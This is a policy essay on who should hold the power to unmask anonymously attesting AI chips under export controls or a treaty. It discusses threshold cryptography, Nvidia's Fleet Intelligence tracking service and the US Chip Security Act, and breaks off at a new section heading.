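# Who should hold the power to unmask an AI chip

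## What unmasking an AI chip means and what a share of that power gives its holder

An AI chip is a processor designed for the very large calculations that train and run AI models. American companies design most of the advanced ones, and the United States restricts their export to certain countries and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, has trouble tracking chips after delivery because owners can resell or move them. BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology, as Avellar and Grunewald point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). One remedy is to have the chip report where it is and what software it runs.

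Such a report can include the chip's identity or omit it. Owners and foreign governments have reasons to prefer reports without identities, but a regulator who finds something wrong will want to know which chip sent the report, so somebody must have the power to find out. One body can hold that power alone or several can hold it jointly, and this choice determines who can identify whose chips.

### Attestation, with and without a name

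An attestation is a statement about a chip's state, software or location, signed by the chip's own hardware with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how attestation can be used for location verification, which means checking where a chip is. A server at a known place (a "landmark") sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key that no other chip has, and the server times the round trip. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds of the challenge, the chip is no more than 600 km away. Using several landmarks narrows the area. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since a congested network also causes delay. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could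 assume a chip is in a forbidden location if its replies do not rule that out.

In this form every reply identifies the chip. Whoever runs the landmark servers learns which chip answered and will recognise it the next time.

Anonymous attestation proves that a statement came from a genuine chip in a group without showing which one. *Enhanced Privacy ID*, which introduced one such scheme for hardware devices, also requires that the verifier be unable to link one authentication by a device to another. The scheme achieves this by giving each device its own private key and using a single public key to check all the devices' signatures. Cryptographers call the general method a group signature.

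Suppose a company runs a data centre with 10,000 AI chips in a country that its export licence approves. Landmark servers nearby send challenges, and each chip answers with an anonymous signature. The regulator checks the signatures against the one public key for genuine chips and times the replies. From this it concludes, without ever receiving a list of the chips, that 10,000 genuine ones are in the approved country.

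If nobody can link two signatures, a single chip could answer 10,000 times without the regulator noticing. Some schemes solve this with a tag that each chip computes from its secret key and the label of the current round of checks. A chip always produces the same tag within a round, so 10,000 different tags mean 10,000 different keys. Every tag changes in the next round, and nobody can match the new tags to the old ones.

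The protection also has limits. The regulator in the example learns how many chips are at the site, because the company set out to prove that, and the network address of the replies may well reveal the building. The regulator does not learn who supplied the chips, whether they were somewhere else last month, or how many more the company has. A signature hides a chip only among the members of its group, so if the group consists of the chips sold to one buyer, every valid signature reveals who the buyer is.

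### Why owners hide identities and why others want them

Someone can learn little from a chip's serial number alone, but a good deal by combining it with other records. Avellar and Grunewald report that some customers of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, buy from it directly, some buy from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others buy through a few large distributors and a diffuse network of resellers worldwide. A list of the chips in a data centre would therefore show an informed reader who supplies its owner. Repeated lists from all of the owner's sites would show how many chips it has and how fast that number is growing.

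The stakes are higher for states. O'Gara and colleagues observe that militaries also develop AI, that information about their capabilities is especially sensitive, and that computing hardware is already a major target for espionage. An identifiable chip that responds from an unmarked building may reveal the location of a military site to a rival. They add that even the fear of leaks could push developers to work faster to stay ahead of what competitors might learn.

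There are equally concrete reasons to reveal a chip's identity. A chip sold for a site in one country may respond from another, and its identity then shows which buyer let it go. An owner may also clone a chip by copying its secret key onto a second device. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the second device could then respond to the landmarks in place of a chip that has been moved, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access to a chip can potentially extract its key. Under a treaty that requires states to declare their chips, a genuine signature may come from a chip that no state has declared.

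A regulator can unmask a chip only if the chip has signed an attestation. Chips in transit or in a warehouse do not respond to requests for one, and a smuggler can leave a chip disconnected from any landmark. According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege in a 2026 US indictment that three men affiliated with Super Micro set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already shipped illegally to China. A demand for attestations would have exposed the replicas, which have no keys and cannot sign. But if the attestations were anonymous, the regulator would not have learned which machines were gone. If 10,000 chips should respond and 9,600 do, the regulator knows that 400 are missing. To learn which 400, it must either rely on the owner to name them or unmask the 9,600 that responded and strike them off the list. A failure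 to respond, which is an obvious sign of smuggling, may therefore call for the most intrusive use of the power to unmask.

### An opening, step by step

Cryptographers call the unmasking of a group signature an opening. In a common design, each anonymous attestation contains the chip's encrypted identity and a proof that this identity is the true one, so a chip cannot produce a valid signature without including its identity. An opening decrypts that identity. When several bodies are to decide jointly, each body, called a holder, has an opening share, which is a part of the secret key needed for decryption.

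An opening might run as follows.

1. The landmark servers receive a valid signature from a place where no licensed chip should be. The regulator stores the attestation with its timing data.
2. The regulator sends the attestation to the holders, with its reasons for wanting the identity.
3. Each holder decides whether the reasons are good enough. A holder that agrees applies its share to the encrypted identity and returns the result, a partial decryption. The share itself never leaves the holder, so the result helps to unmask this one attestation and no other.
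4. Once enough partial decryptions have come in, whoever collects them combines them and obtains the identity of the chip.
5. Someone looks the chip up in the sales record, the record that links a chip's identity to its buyer and approved site.

The fourth step can come with a strong guarantee that the right member is identified. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) defines opening so that it yields the index of a group member and a proof that this member produced the signature. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) stresses that without such a proof, the body that opens signatures could falsely accuse anyone. An accused company or state can check the proof for itself.

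The guarantee covers only the index, which is a position on a list. The issuer, the body that admits members to the group, writes that list. For chips, the issuer would probably be the manufacturer, because the natural time to admit a chip is when it gets its key. The BSI describes schemes that separate the issuer from the opener, so that the issuer cannot identify signers and the opener cannot admit members. Even then, the opener needs the issuer's list to match an index to a physical chip, and the sales record to match the chip to a person or a place.

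No proof covers the sales record that links a chip number to its buyer. The record's keeper can refuse a lookup, take six months over it, or return the wrong buyer. The holders would then have the correct chip number but not the buyer's name. The keeper also learns of every opening that reaches the last step. In effect, it has a veto outside the threshold, which no majority of holders can override. If an agreement distributes the shares carefully but leaves the sales record with one company or government, that body has more power than a share would give it.

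At present no single record would be enough to unmask a chip. US exporters file shipment details electronically before each export, and Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read these filings but the public cannot. However, the filings show cumulative shipments, not what is in a data centre today. General record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs either, although one class of pre-approved foreign data centres must keep them and report twice a year. A chip that has passed through a distributor and two resellers may appear in the records of four companies in four countries.

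Several proposals would fill the gap, though they differ on who would keep the record. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry of serial numbers and owners at BIS, but concede that covering re-exports would require cooperation that foreign governments may not give. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that trusted companies notify the authorities of every resale or relocation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that owners register chips and their locations with a central regulator and update the entry at each sale, which it rates as feasible within a year. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise says that governance through chips requires some way to track who owns them. None of these proposals assumes anonymous chips, so none addresses the power over anonymity that a registry would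 give its keeper. Giving copies of the record to several bodies would weaken the keeper's veto, but each of those bodies would then also have the customer list that owners wanted to protect.

### The power to open and the power to block

Dividing the key guards against the corruption of a single holder. *Fully Distributed Group Signatures* points out that when one manager can trace signatures, corrupting that manager completely destroys anonymity. The paper instead gives the task to a set of servers, and a minimum number of them must act together. That minimum is called the threshold. It is written "t of n", meaning that any t of the n shares are enough.

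Take 2 of 3. The mathematics behind it resembles drawing a straight line. Let the secret key be the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and give each of three holders one other point on the line. A single point fits infinitely many lines, so one holder alone knows nothing about the key. Any two points fix the line. (In practice the holders combine partial decryptions and never reconstruct the key, but the counting is the same.)

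An opening coalition is a set of holders with enough shares to open. A blocking coalition is a set whose refusal makes an opening impossible. If opening takes t of n shares, blocking takes n − t + 1. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two holders can open or block, but one holder can do neither if the other two disagree.

| Threshold | Shares needed to open | Refusals needed to block | What one holder can do alone |
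|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | Open |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | Block |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | Neither |

The two middle columns always add up to n + 1. Raising the threshold by one share gives owners more protection against a hasty or abusive opening, but it also means one fewer holder is needed to shield a smuggler. Ghadafi's *Efficient Distributed Tag-Based Encryption and its Application to Group Signatures* first constructs a scheme with the highest possible threshold, in which all managers must take part before anyone can trace a signature. This requires the least trust in any one manager, but it gives each of them a veto. Ghadafi notes that a threshold version follows easily, so the choice between the two is political rather than technical.

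Counting shares can mislead when the holders are not independent, so it is more useful to count the governments that can compel or forbid a share's use. A compelled share is one whose holder must use it when a government gives the order. For example, the holders in a 2 of 3 scheme might be the US Department of Commerce, an American chipmaker and an American trustee. If US law lets the government command the chipmaker and the trustee, the government alone decides whether to unmask a chip. A law can also forbid a holder to cooperate, which makes its share unavailable and helps anyone who wants to block unmasking.

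Some parties may also be able to identify a chip without any shares, in which case a threshold would not constrain them. Faonio, Fiore and colleagues warn in *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID* that subverted hardware could leak identifying information through its own signatures. A chipmaker that wanted to, or was forced to by its government, might then read identities that the scheme is meant to hide. Tee and Happel propose recognising chips by physical fingerprints instead of keys, as a defence against cloned keys, and report re-identification rates of up to 100 per cent in small tests. If the method works on large fleets, someone with a library of fingerprints could perhaps recognise a chip without any holder's help.

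### Two settings: one state's export controls and a treaty among rivals

Who should have the shares depends on what the openings are for, and two uses dominate the discussion of AI chips.

Under export controls, the exporting state alone makes the rules. That state, in practice mostly the United States, decides which chips need a licence and can punish those who break its terms. The buyer accepts conditions when it buys the chips. American rules follow the goods, so a foreign reseller remains liable under US law. But Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to trace chips through a foreign company without formal cooperation between the governments, because tracing requires access to company records and possibly inspections abroad. The host state, where the chip runs, therefore has influence even though it did not write the rules. The target of an opening is normally a company or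 a smuggling ring. The exporting state will want quick openings and few vetoes.

Under a treaty, every party is both an inspector and a possible target. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. Verification must therefore work against states that are determined to conceal a violation, without giving away their models, data or code. The inspected state, whose compliance unmasking a chip would test, will often also be the host state, and some of the chips may belong to its army. The paper also lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of features built into chips. A state that imports its chips from a rival has reason to worry about what the rival put in them.

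The same 2 of 3 arrangement works very differently here. Suppose the United States, China and an international agency each hold a share. If the United States wants to open a chip in a Chinese data centre and China objects, the agency decides, and the same is true if China wants to open an American chip. Neither rival can open the other's chips or protect its own without the agency's support. Under a 3 of 3 arrangement, the inspected state could block any inquiry into itself. The scheme could still be useful, because a treaty can attach consequences to refusal. Baker and colleagues mention that parties could presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. It is hard to say in advance how often a state would accept that presumption to protect a military secret.

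### Five questions for every case

Formal thresholds show only part of what a share of the power gives its holder, so any body that can unmask chips, or something comparable, needs the same examination.

1. Who can open? The answer should include the keeper of the sales record or its equivalent, and anyone who can bypass the holders.
2. Who can block, by withholding a share, by withholding the record, or simply by delay? A smuggler may need only a few weeks to move a chip.
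3. Who can be compelled? A holder's independence depends on the law of the place where its staff, its servers and its revenue are.
4. Who learns of an opening? The holders see the request, and whoever combines the partial decryptions sees the identity. The owner of the chip may hear nothing, which protects an investigation and also conceals abuse. In a treaty, the bare fact that one state asked about a certain site can reveal what its intelligence services know.
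5. What happens when a holder leaves? If one of three holders resigns, goes bankrupt or loses its share, 2 of 3 becomes 2 of 2, and each of the remaining holders gains a veto. If a second one goes, nobody can open anything. A holder that leaves and keeps its share raises the opposite worry. The others can issue new shares that do not combine with the old ones, but this protects owners only if enough of them delete what they had before.

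### How far practice has come

Anonymous attestations and methods of dividing the power to open them exist separately, but no AI chip system in use appears to combine the two, and no published proposal appears to specify who should have shares of that power.

Anonymous attestation is old and widespread in ordinary computers. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, adopted a version called direct anonymous attestation for the security chips in PCs. *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* describes it as a group signature scheme without the ability to open signatures, but with a mechanism to detect rogue members. The best-known standard in this area thus lets nobody unmask a device, so the question of who may do so doesn't arise. Cryptographers have also published constructions for threshold opening, with security proofs.

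Work on AI chips has gone the other way and relies on identification. The leading method of location verification uses modern chips' ability to "cryptographically attest to their identity", as Grunewald put it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. O'Gara and colleagues would keep the chips' public keys in a registry and check attestations against an ownership record. Nvidia's monitoring service covers the inventory of an operator's entire fleet, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. *V-GAP* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, comes somewhat closer to privacy. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and discloses nothing else, to establish that a machine is inside an approved zone. This hides the machine's coordinates,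 which are a different secret from the chip's identity.

Some proposals divide control over AI chips among several parties, but the powers they divide do not include unmasking. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a protocol in which several parties must sign before a large training run can begin, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

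The hardware is not ready for the harder of the two settings either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as on-chip counters that measure computation, are among the least mature. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around checks built into or attached to chips until research makes substantial progress.

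Evidence about who can be trusted with opening shares must therefore come mostly from bodies that have held, or been offered, a comparable power over bank records, encrypted telephones, internet infrastructure or weapons sites. These cases are good evidence of how governments and companies behave once they have a key or a veto. They are weaker evidence on questions specific to chips, especially how often anyone would ask for an opening and whether the requests would concern one chip at a time or 9,600.

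## The chipmaker as holder: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia can already identify many of its chips after selling them. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, covers the graphics processing units (GPUs) that data centres use for AI, and was at first optional. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence does not anonymise chips, so Nvidia can identify each one without any other holder's help. The service is therefore good evidence of what a chipmaker can do before it receives an opening share.

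### What the service collects and checks

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends Nvidia's cloud service a stream of readings, including power use, temperature, memory use, errors, and driver and firmware versions. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a newly enrolled machine appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes. The customer can download the whole inventory as a file. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period.

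Because the agent runs on a computer that the customer controls, a dishonest customer could falsify these readings. A separate integrity check is harder to fake, since it relies on the GPU's own signature. As Nvidia explained when it made the service generally available, the check runs daily or on demand:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia.
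3. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service compares the evidence with reference values, which Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The result also includes the driver and firmware versions, as Nvidia's *GPU Claims* sets out, and a check on the random number sent with the request. That check stops a customer from replaying an old report from a chip that has since left.

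The integrity check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, two recent generations of Nvidia chips. Owners of the older Hopper chips can enrol them but cannot have them attested. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the hardware, because Transformer reports a successful demonstration of attested location checks on the H100, a Hopper chip.

### How well it can locate a chip

Passing the integrity check shows that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but not where it is. According to the user guide, customers label the location themselves by sorting their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. Nvidia describes no test of whether they do so truthfully.

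There is still evidence of a real location check. Reuters reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) that Nvidia had built an optional feature that could indicate which country a chip was in. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, added in *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* that the software times signals between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers, and locates chips about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. If the agent answers those signals, a customer could leave a machine in the approved country to reply for a chip somewhere else. Having the GPU sign each timed reply would prevent this, because only that GPU could produce the signature. Neither the user guide nor the launch post specifies which method Nvidia uses.

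Press coverage of the November announcement gave the accuracy as about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) took that number from the website Tech Times, which attributed it to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's figure is for location checks by signal timing in general and did not come from testing Fleet Intelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for mandatory checks, gives a median of about 60 miles for the same family of methods. Either level of accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which matters most for smuggling, but not to reliably tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait. Measuring distance also cannot show who is renting the chip.

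CSET's judgement of the methods is more troubling for Nvidia than the number of miles. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that they had assessed five categories of location check by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. Inventory management tools, which Fleet Intelligence most resembles in Nvidia's own documentation, fell short on security. If Nvidia's timing check uses signed replies, the service belongs with signal timing, but outsiders can't know that unless Nvidia publishes the details.

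### From an option to a requirement

Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the pressure to all neoclouds outside the United States and said customers would use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". It also said it would keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery.

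Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs at that point, by Nvidia's count. Nvidia did not say how many of its chips were in use in total, so the share covered cannot be calculated. The number looks modest compared with an estimate, cited by Tavenner, that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. People who hold smuggled chips are also the least likely to enrol them. As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia gave no start date or list of affected chips, and did not explain what would happen to an operator that declined. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would receive data outside audits.

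Eighteen days before the announcement, MIT Technology Review had published an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the bill's requirements ("yeah, of course we can do this"), but "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

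Foster's account deserves some caution because Foster is promoting a bill and has no document to support the account. But Nvidia's conduct does support it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that the company had already acknowledged it could feasibly develop a system to transmit limited data, including location. Nvidia then built such a tool and, soon after the interview, required a whole class of customers to use it.

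The association may be sincere. It represents many companies, some of which may have nothing like Nvidia's attestation service, and a method that works for willing customers may fail against determined smugglers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, partly because a location means little without context. For example, a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That objection is mainly about what a location proves, and it does not refute Foster's narrower claim that Nvidia can obtain the location.

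The episode raises a practical difficulty in choosing who should hold this power. The chipmaker knows best whether a check would work, but it also has to bear the costs, and it can stay silent or let a trade association answer for it. A regulator that depends on the chipmaker for technical advice would have trouble telling whether the company can't implement a check or doesn't want to.

### Power without a share

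Even if Nvidia's chips signed anonymously and other bodies held all the opening shares, Nvidia would still have several ways to identify a chip or to stop anyone else from identifying it.

A GPU's attestation can be trusted only because Nvidia vouches for the key behind it. Nvidia would probably be the issuer under an anonymous scheme, and if it kept a copy of each chip's secret key, it could unmask some attestations without help from whoever holds the unmasking power. For example, if chips add a tag for each round of checks, Nvidia could compute that round's tag for every chip it had made and look for the match. For a million chips, this would probably take minutes on an ordinary computer. Nvidia could also use the copied keys to sign as any chip, and so make an honest owner's chip appear to be in a forbidden country. A careful design would have each chip generate its own secret key and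 never release it. Outsiders would then have to verify that the chip, which Nvidia designs, actually does this.

Nvidia also signs the firmware, the low-level software that controls what the chip reports. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that adding location checks to existing chips would take little work, because they already have the communication hardware and Nvidia would only need to issue an update. An update could also switch the checks off, or add the hidden identifying marks that Faonio and colleagues warn about.

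Customers who choose a different verifier still depend on Nvidia. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, checks attestations for customers. It verifies evidence from Intel processors itself, but it forwards evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia's service and passes on the answer. Nvidia decides which firmware counts as correct, so it could make an unaltered chip fail or an altered one pass.

Sales records are currently Nvidia's weakest tool, because the company often knows only the first buyer in a chain of resellers. Fleet Intelligence narrows this gap by linking each enrolled machine to the account of the company that operates it and checking daily whether the machine is still reporting. If every neocloud outside the United States complied, Nvidia would have a current record of who operates which chips in much of the industry, which neither BIS nor anyone else has.

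An opening share would add little to the power Nvidia already has, and would add more to the US government's power if the government can order Nvidia to use the share. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the shares might be held by the US Department of Commerce, Nvidia and an independent trustee. Nvidia can block an opening in practice with or without a share, by failing to look up the buyer. The share would let it complete an opening together with either of the other two. But if the government can order Nvidia to use the share, the Commerce Department can have any chip opened over the trustee's objection. If only the Commerce Department and the trustee held shares, both would have to agree.

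A design could take away Nvidia's other powers by storing secrets only on the chips, having outside experts inspect the firmware and keeping copies of the sales record in several places. Nvidia would then need a share to have any say in unmasking a chip. Owners might even want it to have one, since it has commercial reasons to resist casual inquiries about its customers. But it could protect them only as long as the law allowed it to refuse.

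### What speaks for the chipmaker and against it

Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence partly on its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, and it can probably tell a broken chip from a missing one better than any government agency can. It can also get results in minutes, while an inspection abroad may require a visa and an invitation.

Another advantage is that customers accept conditions from a supplier that their governments might not accept from Washington. Washington may need a foreign government's cooperation to trace a chip, but Nvidia can make the tool a condition of doing business. For example, Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with customers in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new American rules "another hurdle",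 but said his company would promise to implement Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

But Nvidia has a commercial reason to avoid strict checks. It earns money on a chip whether the chip stays in Malaysia or moves on to China, and a strict check may lose it the next order. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling, Nvidia gave no direct answer and described the known diversion as "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power. Bot Mutiny also relays a New York Times report that a Commerce Department inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm under investigation for smuggling Nvidia's chips, stopped after Nvidia became involved. The account is third-hand, and Megaspeed disputes the reports about its business. If the account is accurate, Nvidia has already influenced the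 kind of investigation that unmasking a chip would help.

*Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes, citing Bloomberg, that the new requirement breaks with Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. It came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions from lawmakers. A company that adopts a policy under such pressure can relax it when the pressure fades, unless a law or contract prevents it. To give its promises more weight, Nvidia has created a board committee on export controls and appointed a chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. These changes may well improve Nvidia's conduct, but they are internal to the company.

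Foreign customers worry more about exposure to the US government. Nvidia is an American company and needs American licences for many of its sales, so even an informal request from Washington is hard to refuse. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly placed tracking devices in shipments at high risk of diversion to China. A database that already lists operators and their chips would let the authorities find out where chips go without such devices.

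Nvidia has tried to reassure buyers, some of the most suspicious of them in China, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It has also published the agent's source code and says that the agent only reads data and cannot change the server's configuration. A customer can therefore check what leaves its machines, but not what Nvidia does with the data afterwards, and publishing the agent's code doesn't open the chip's firmware to inspection. Even without any government involved, the readings show Nvidia how many GPUs a company has and how busy they are, which is useful to Nvidia when it negotiates the price of the next batch.

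### The five questions applied to Nvidia

Nvidia can identify an enrolled chip on its own. The customer can identify its own machines, and BIS can identify chips through an audit. This amounts to a threshold of one, except that identification is continuous and nobody has to give a reason for it.

The operator can block unmasking most easily, by removing the agent or disconnecting the server, and the chip will keep computing. Nvidia would notice that the machine had stopped reporting, but its only obvious sanctions are commercial, such as refusing further sales. Nvidia can also block unmasking by ending a customer's access to the service or not investigating a suspicious report.

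The United States can compel Nvidia, as it can any company under its jurisdiction. The host state instead has authority over the operator, and could forbid companies on its territory to run the agent. A neocloud might then have to choose between obeying its government and satisfying its supplier.

In the kind of audit Nvidia describes, the customer produces the evidence, so it knows about the request. If BIS went to Nvidia directly, the customer might never find out. No independent body would have a record of the request, because Nvidia would have no other holder to consult.

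Nvidia would be hard to replace. If it closed its attestation service, or lost permission to offer it in some country, a successor would need Nvidia's reference values and list of valid certificates, and would still depend on Nvidia for signed firmware updates. Chips already in use would keep the keys Nvidia gave them for as long as they ran.

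## The exporting government as holder: the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's tracking requirement binds only its own customers, and Nvidia can withdraw it at any time. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would instead create a legal duty to check on exported AI chips and put the Commerce Department in charge. US courts would have very little say in which chips the department identifies, and foreign governments and international bodies would have none.

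Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then worked to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that Senate leaders planned to include it, along with two other bills that restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

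Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker who had to agree, and cites a Bloomberg report that leaders could release the defence package within days. The Act is therefore close to passing, but its final wording may differ from the detailed text Huizenga offered in June.

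### How many chips go missing

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET gave Tavenner two reasons why smugglers get around the restrictions. Factories outside the United States make most of the American-designed chips sold abroad, so US officers have few chances to intercept them. And every company in the resale chain can divert chips.

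Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three likely routes for chips into China, including university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. Smugglers supply other countries too. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

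Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, and the number of chips in those schemes is a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have used these cases to build statistical models that estimate the rest. The 450,000 chips in the estimate cited earlier would be enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

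Any such estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose, for illustration, that the known schemes moved 50,000 chips. The total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggling went undetected, and 500,000 if 90 per cent did. Feldgoise names both percentages as possibilities, so an estimate could conceivably be off by a factor of five. More prosecutions would not resolve this uncertainty, because they could reflect either more smuggling or better detection.

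### What Commerce could demand

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) proposed in June, covers AI chips for data centres and the computers that contain them. It identifies them by the codes that US export rules already use for restricted chips, and adds functionally equivalent products. It excludes ordinary processors, network switches and all chips inside the United States.

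Every covered chip that goes abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary of Commerce chooses. These mechanisms would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic written confirmation that all the chips are still there, from an American company or another that the Secretary considers reliable
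- location checks by signal timing, using trusted landmark servers
- any other method that, in the Secretary's judgement, shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill calls the written confirmation an attestation, but a company provides it, not a chip. An American company that provides one must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud provider in Japan might only have to send a letter twice a year, while a reseller's customer in Malaysia might have to answer signals every day.

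Commerce would have 210 days to study the options and report to Congress, and a year to issue a final rule. The rule "may include" a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of destinations of concern. The June text does not settle who would have that duty, but that party would first get a "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism.

The department could also verify the ownership and location of any exported chip however it sees fit, and keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. To fill the record, it could demand information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips. If Commerce used this power fully, it would have the sales record needed to unmask a chip, and could look up a chip without any other body's agreement.

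The June text gives the host state no role in this process, though it tells Commerce to explain how the rules can work in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws, and to be flexible where those laws require it. Commerce would not need a judge's approval to identify a chip. The text applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts export control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review. A person accused of smuggling would still get a trial, but long after the chip had been identified. Congress would receive reports on the technology, not on individual identifications.

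### How the bill changed in committee

The committee gave Commerce more time and more choice but also extended the department's reach. Edits in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) leave much of the May wording unchanged. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its deadlines with those of the March version. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes who would have to provide information under the March version.

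| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Mechanisms on the chip that verify its location | Any accepted mechanism, including audits |
| Deadline for mechanisms and reporting | 180 days | One year |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Failure to confirm that a chip is not in a destination of concern, or evidence of tampering |
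| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional |
| Who must supply information | Holders of export licences and other authorisations | Also companies that need no licence |

Rehman, a blogger who wants faster action, assumes that industry pressure caused the delays. The new trigger for reports is probably more important than the dates. Under the May wording, a company had to report a diversion only if it learned of one, and a chip that stopped responding would not necessarily reveal a diversion. Under the March wording, the company would have to report the lack of response itself, as in the case of the data centre where 400 of 10,000 chips fail to respond. The June text then weakened this provision by making the reporting duty an optional part of the final rule, where the March version had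 required it.

### Which checks work, and at what cost

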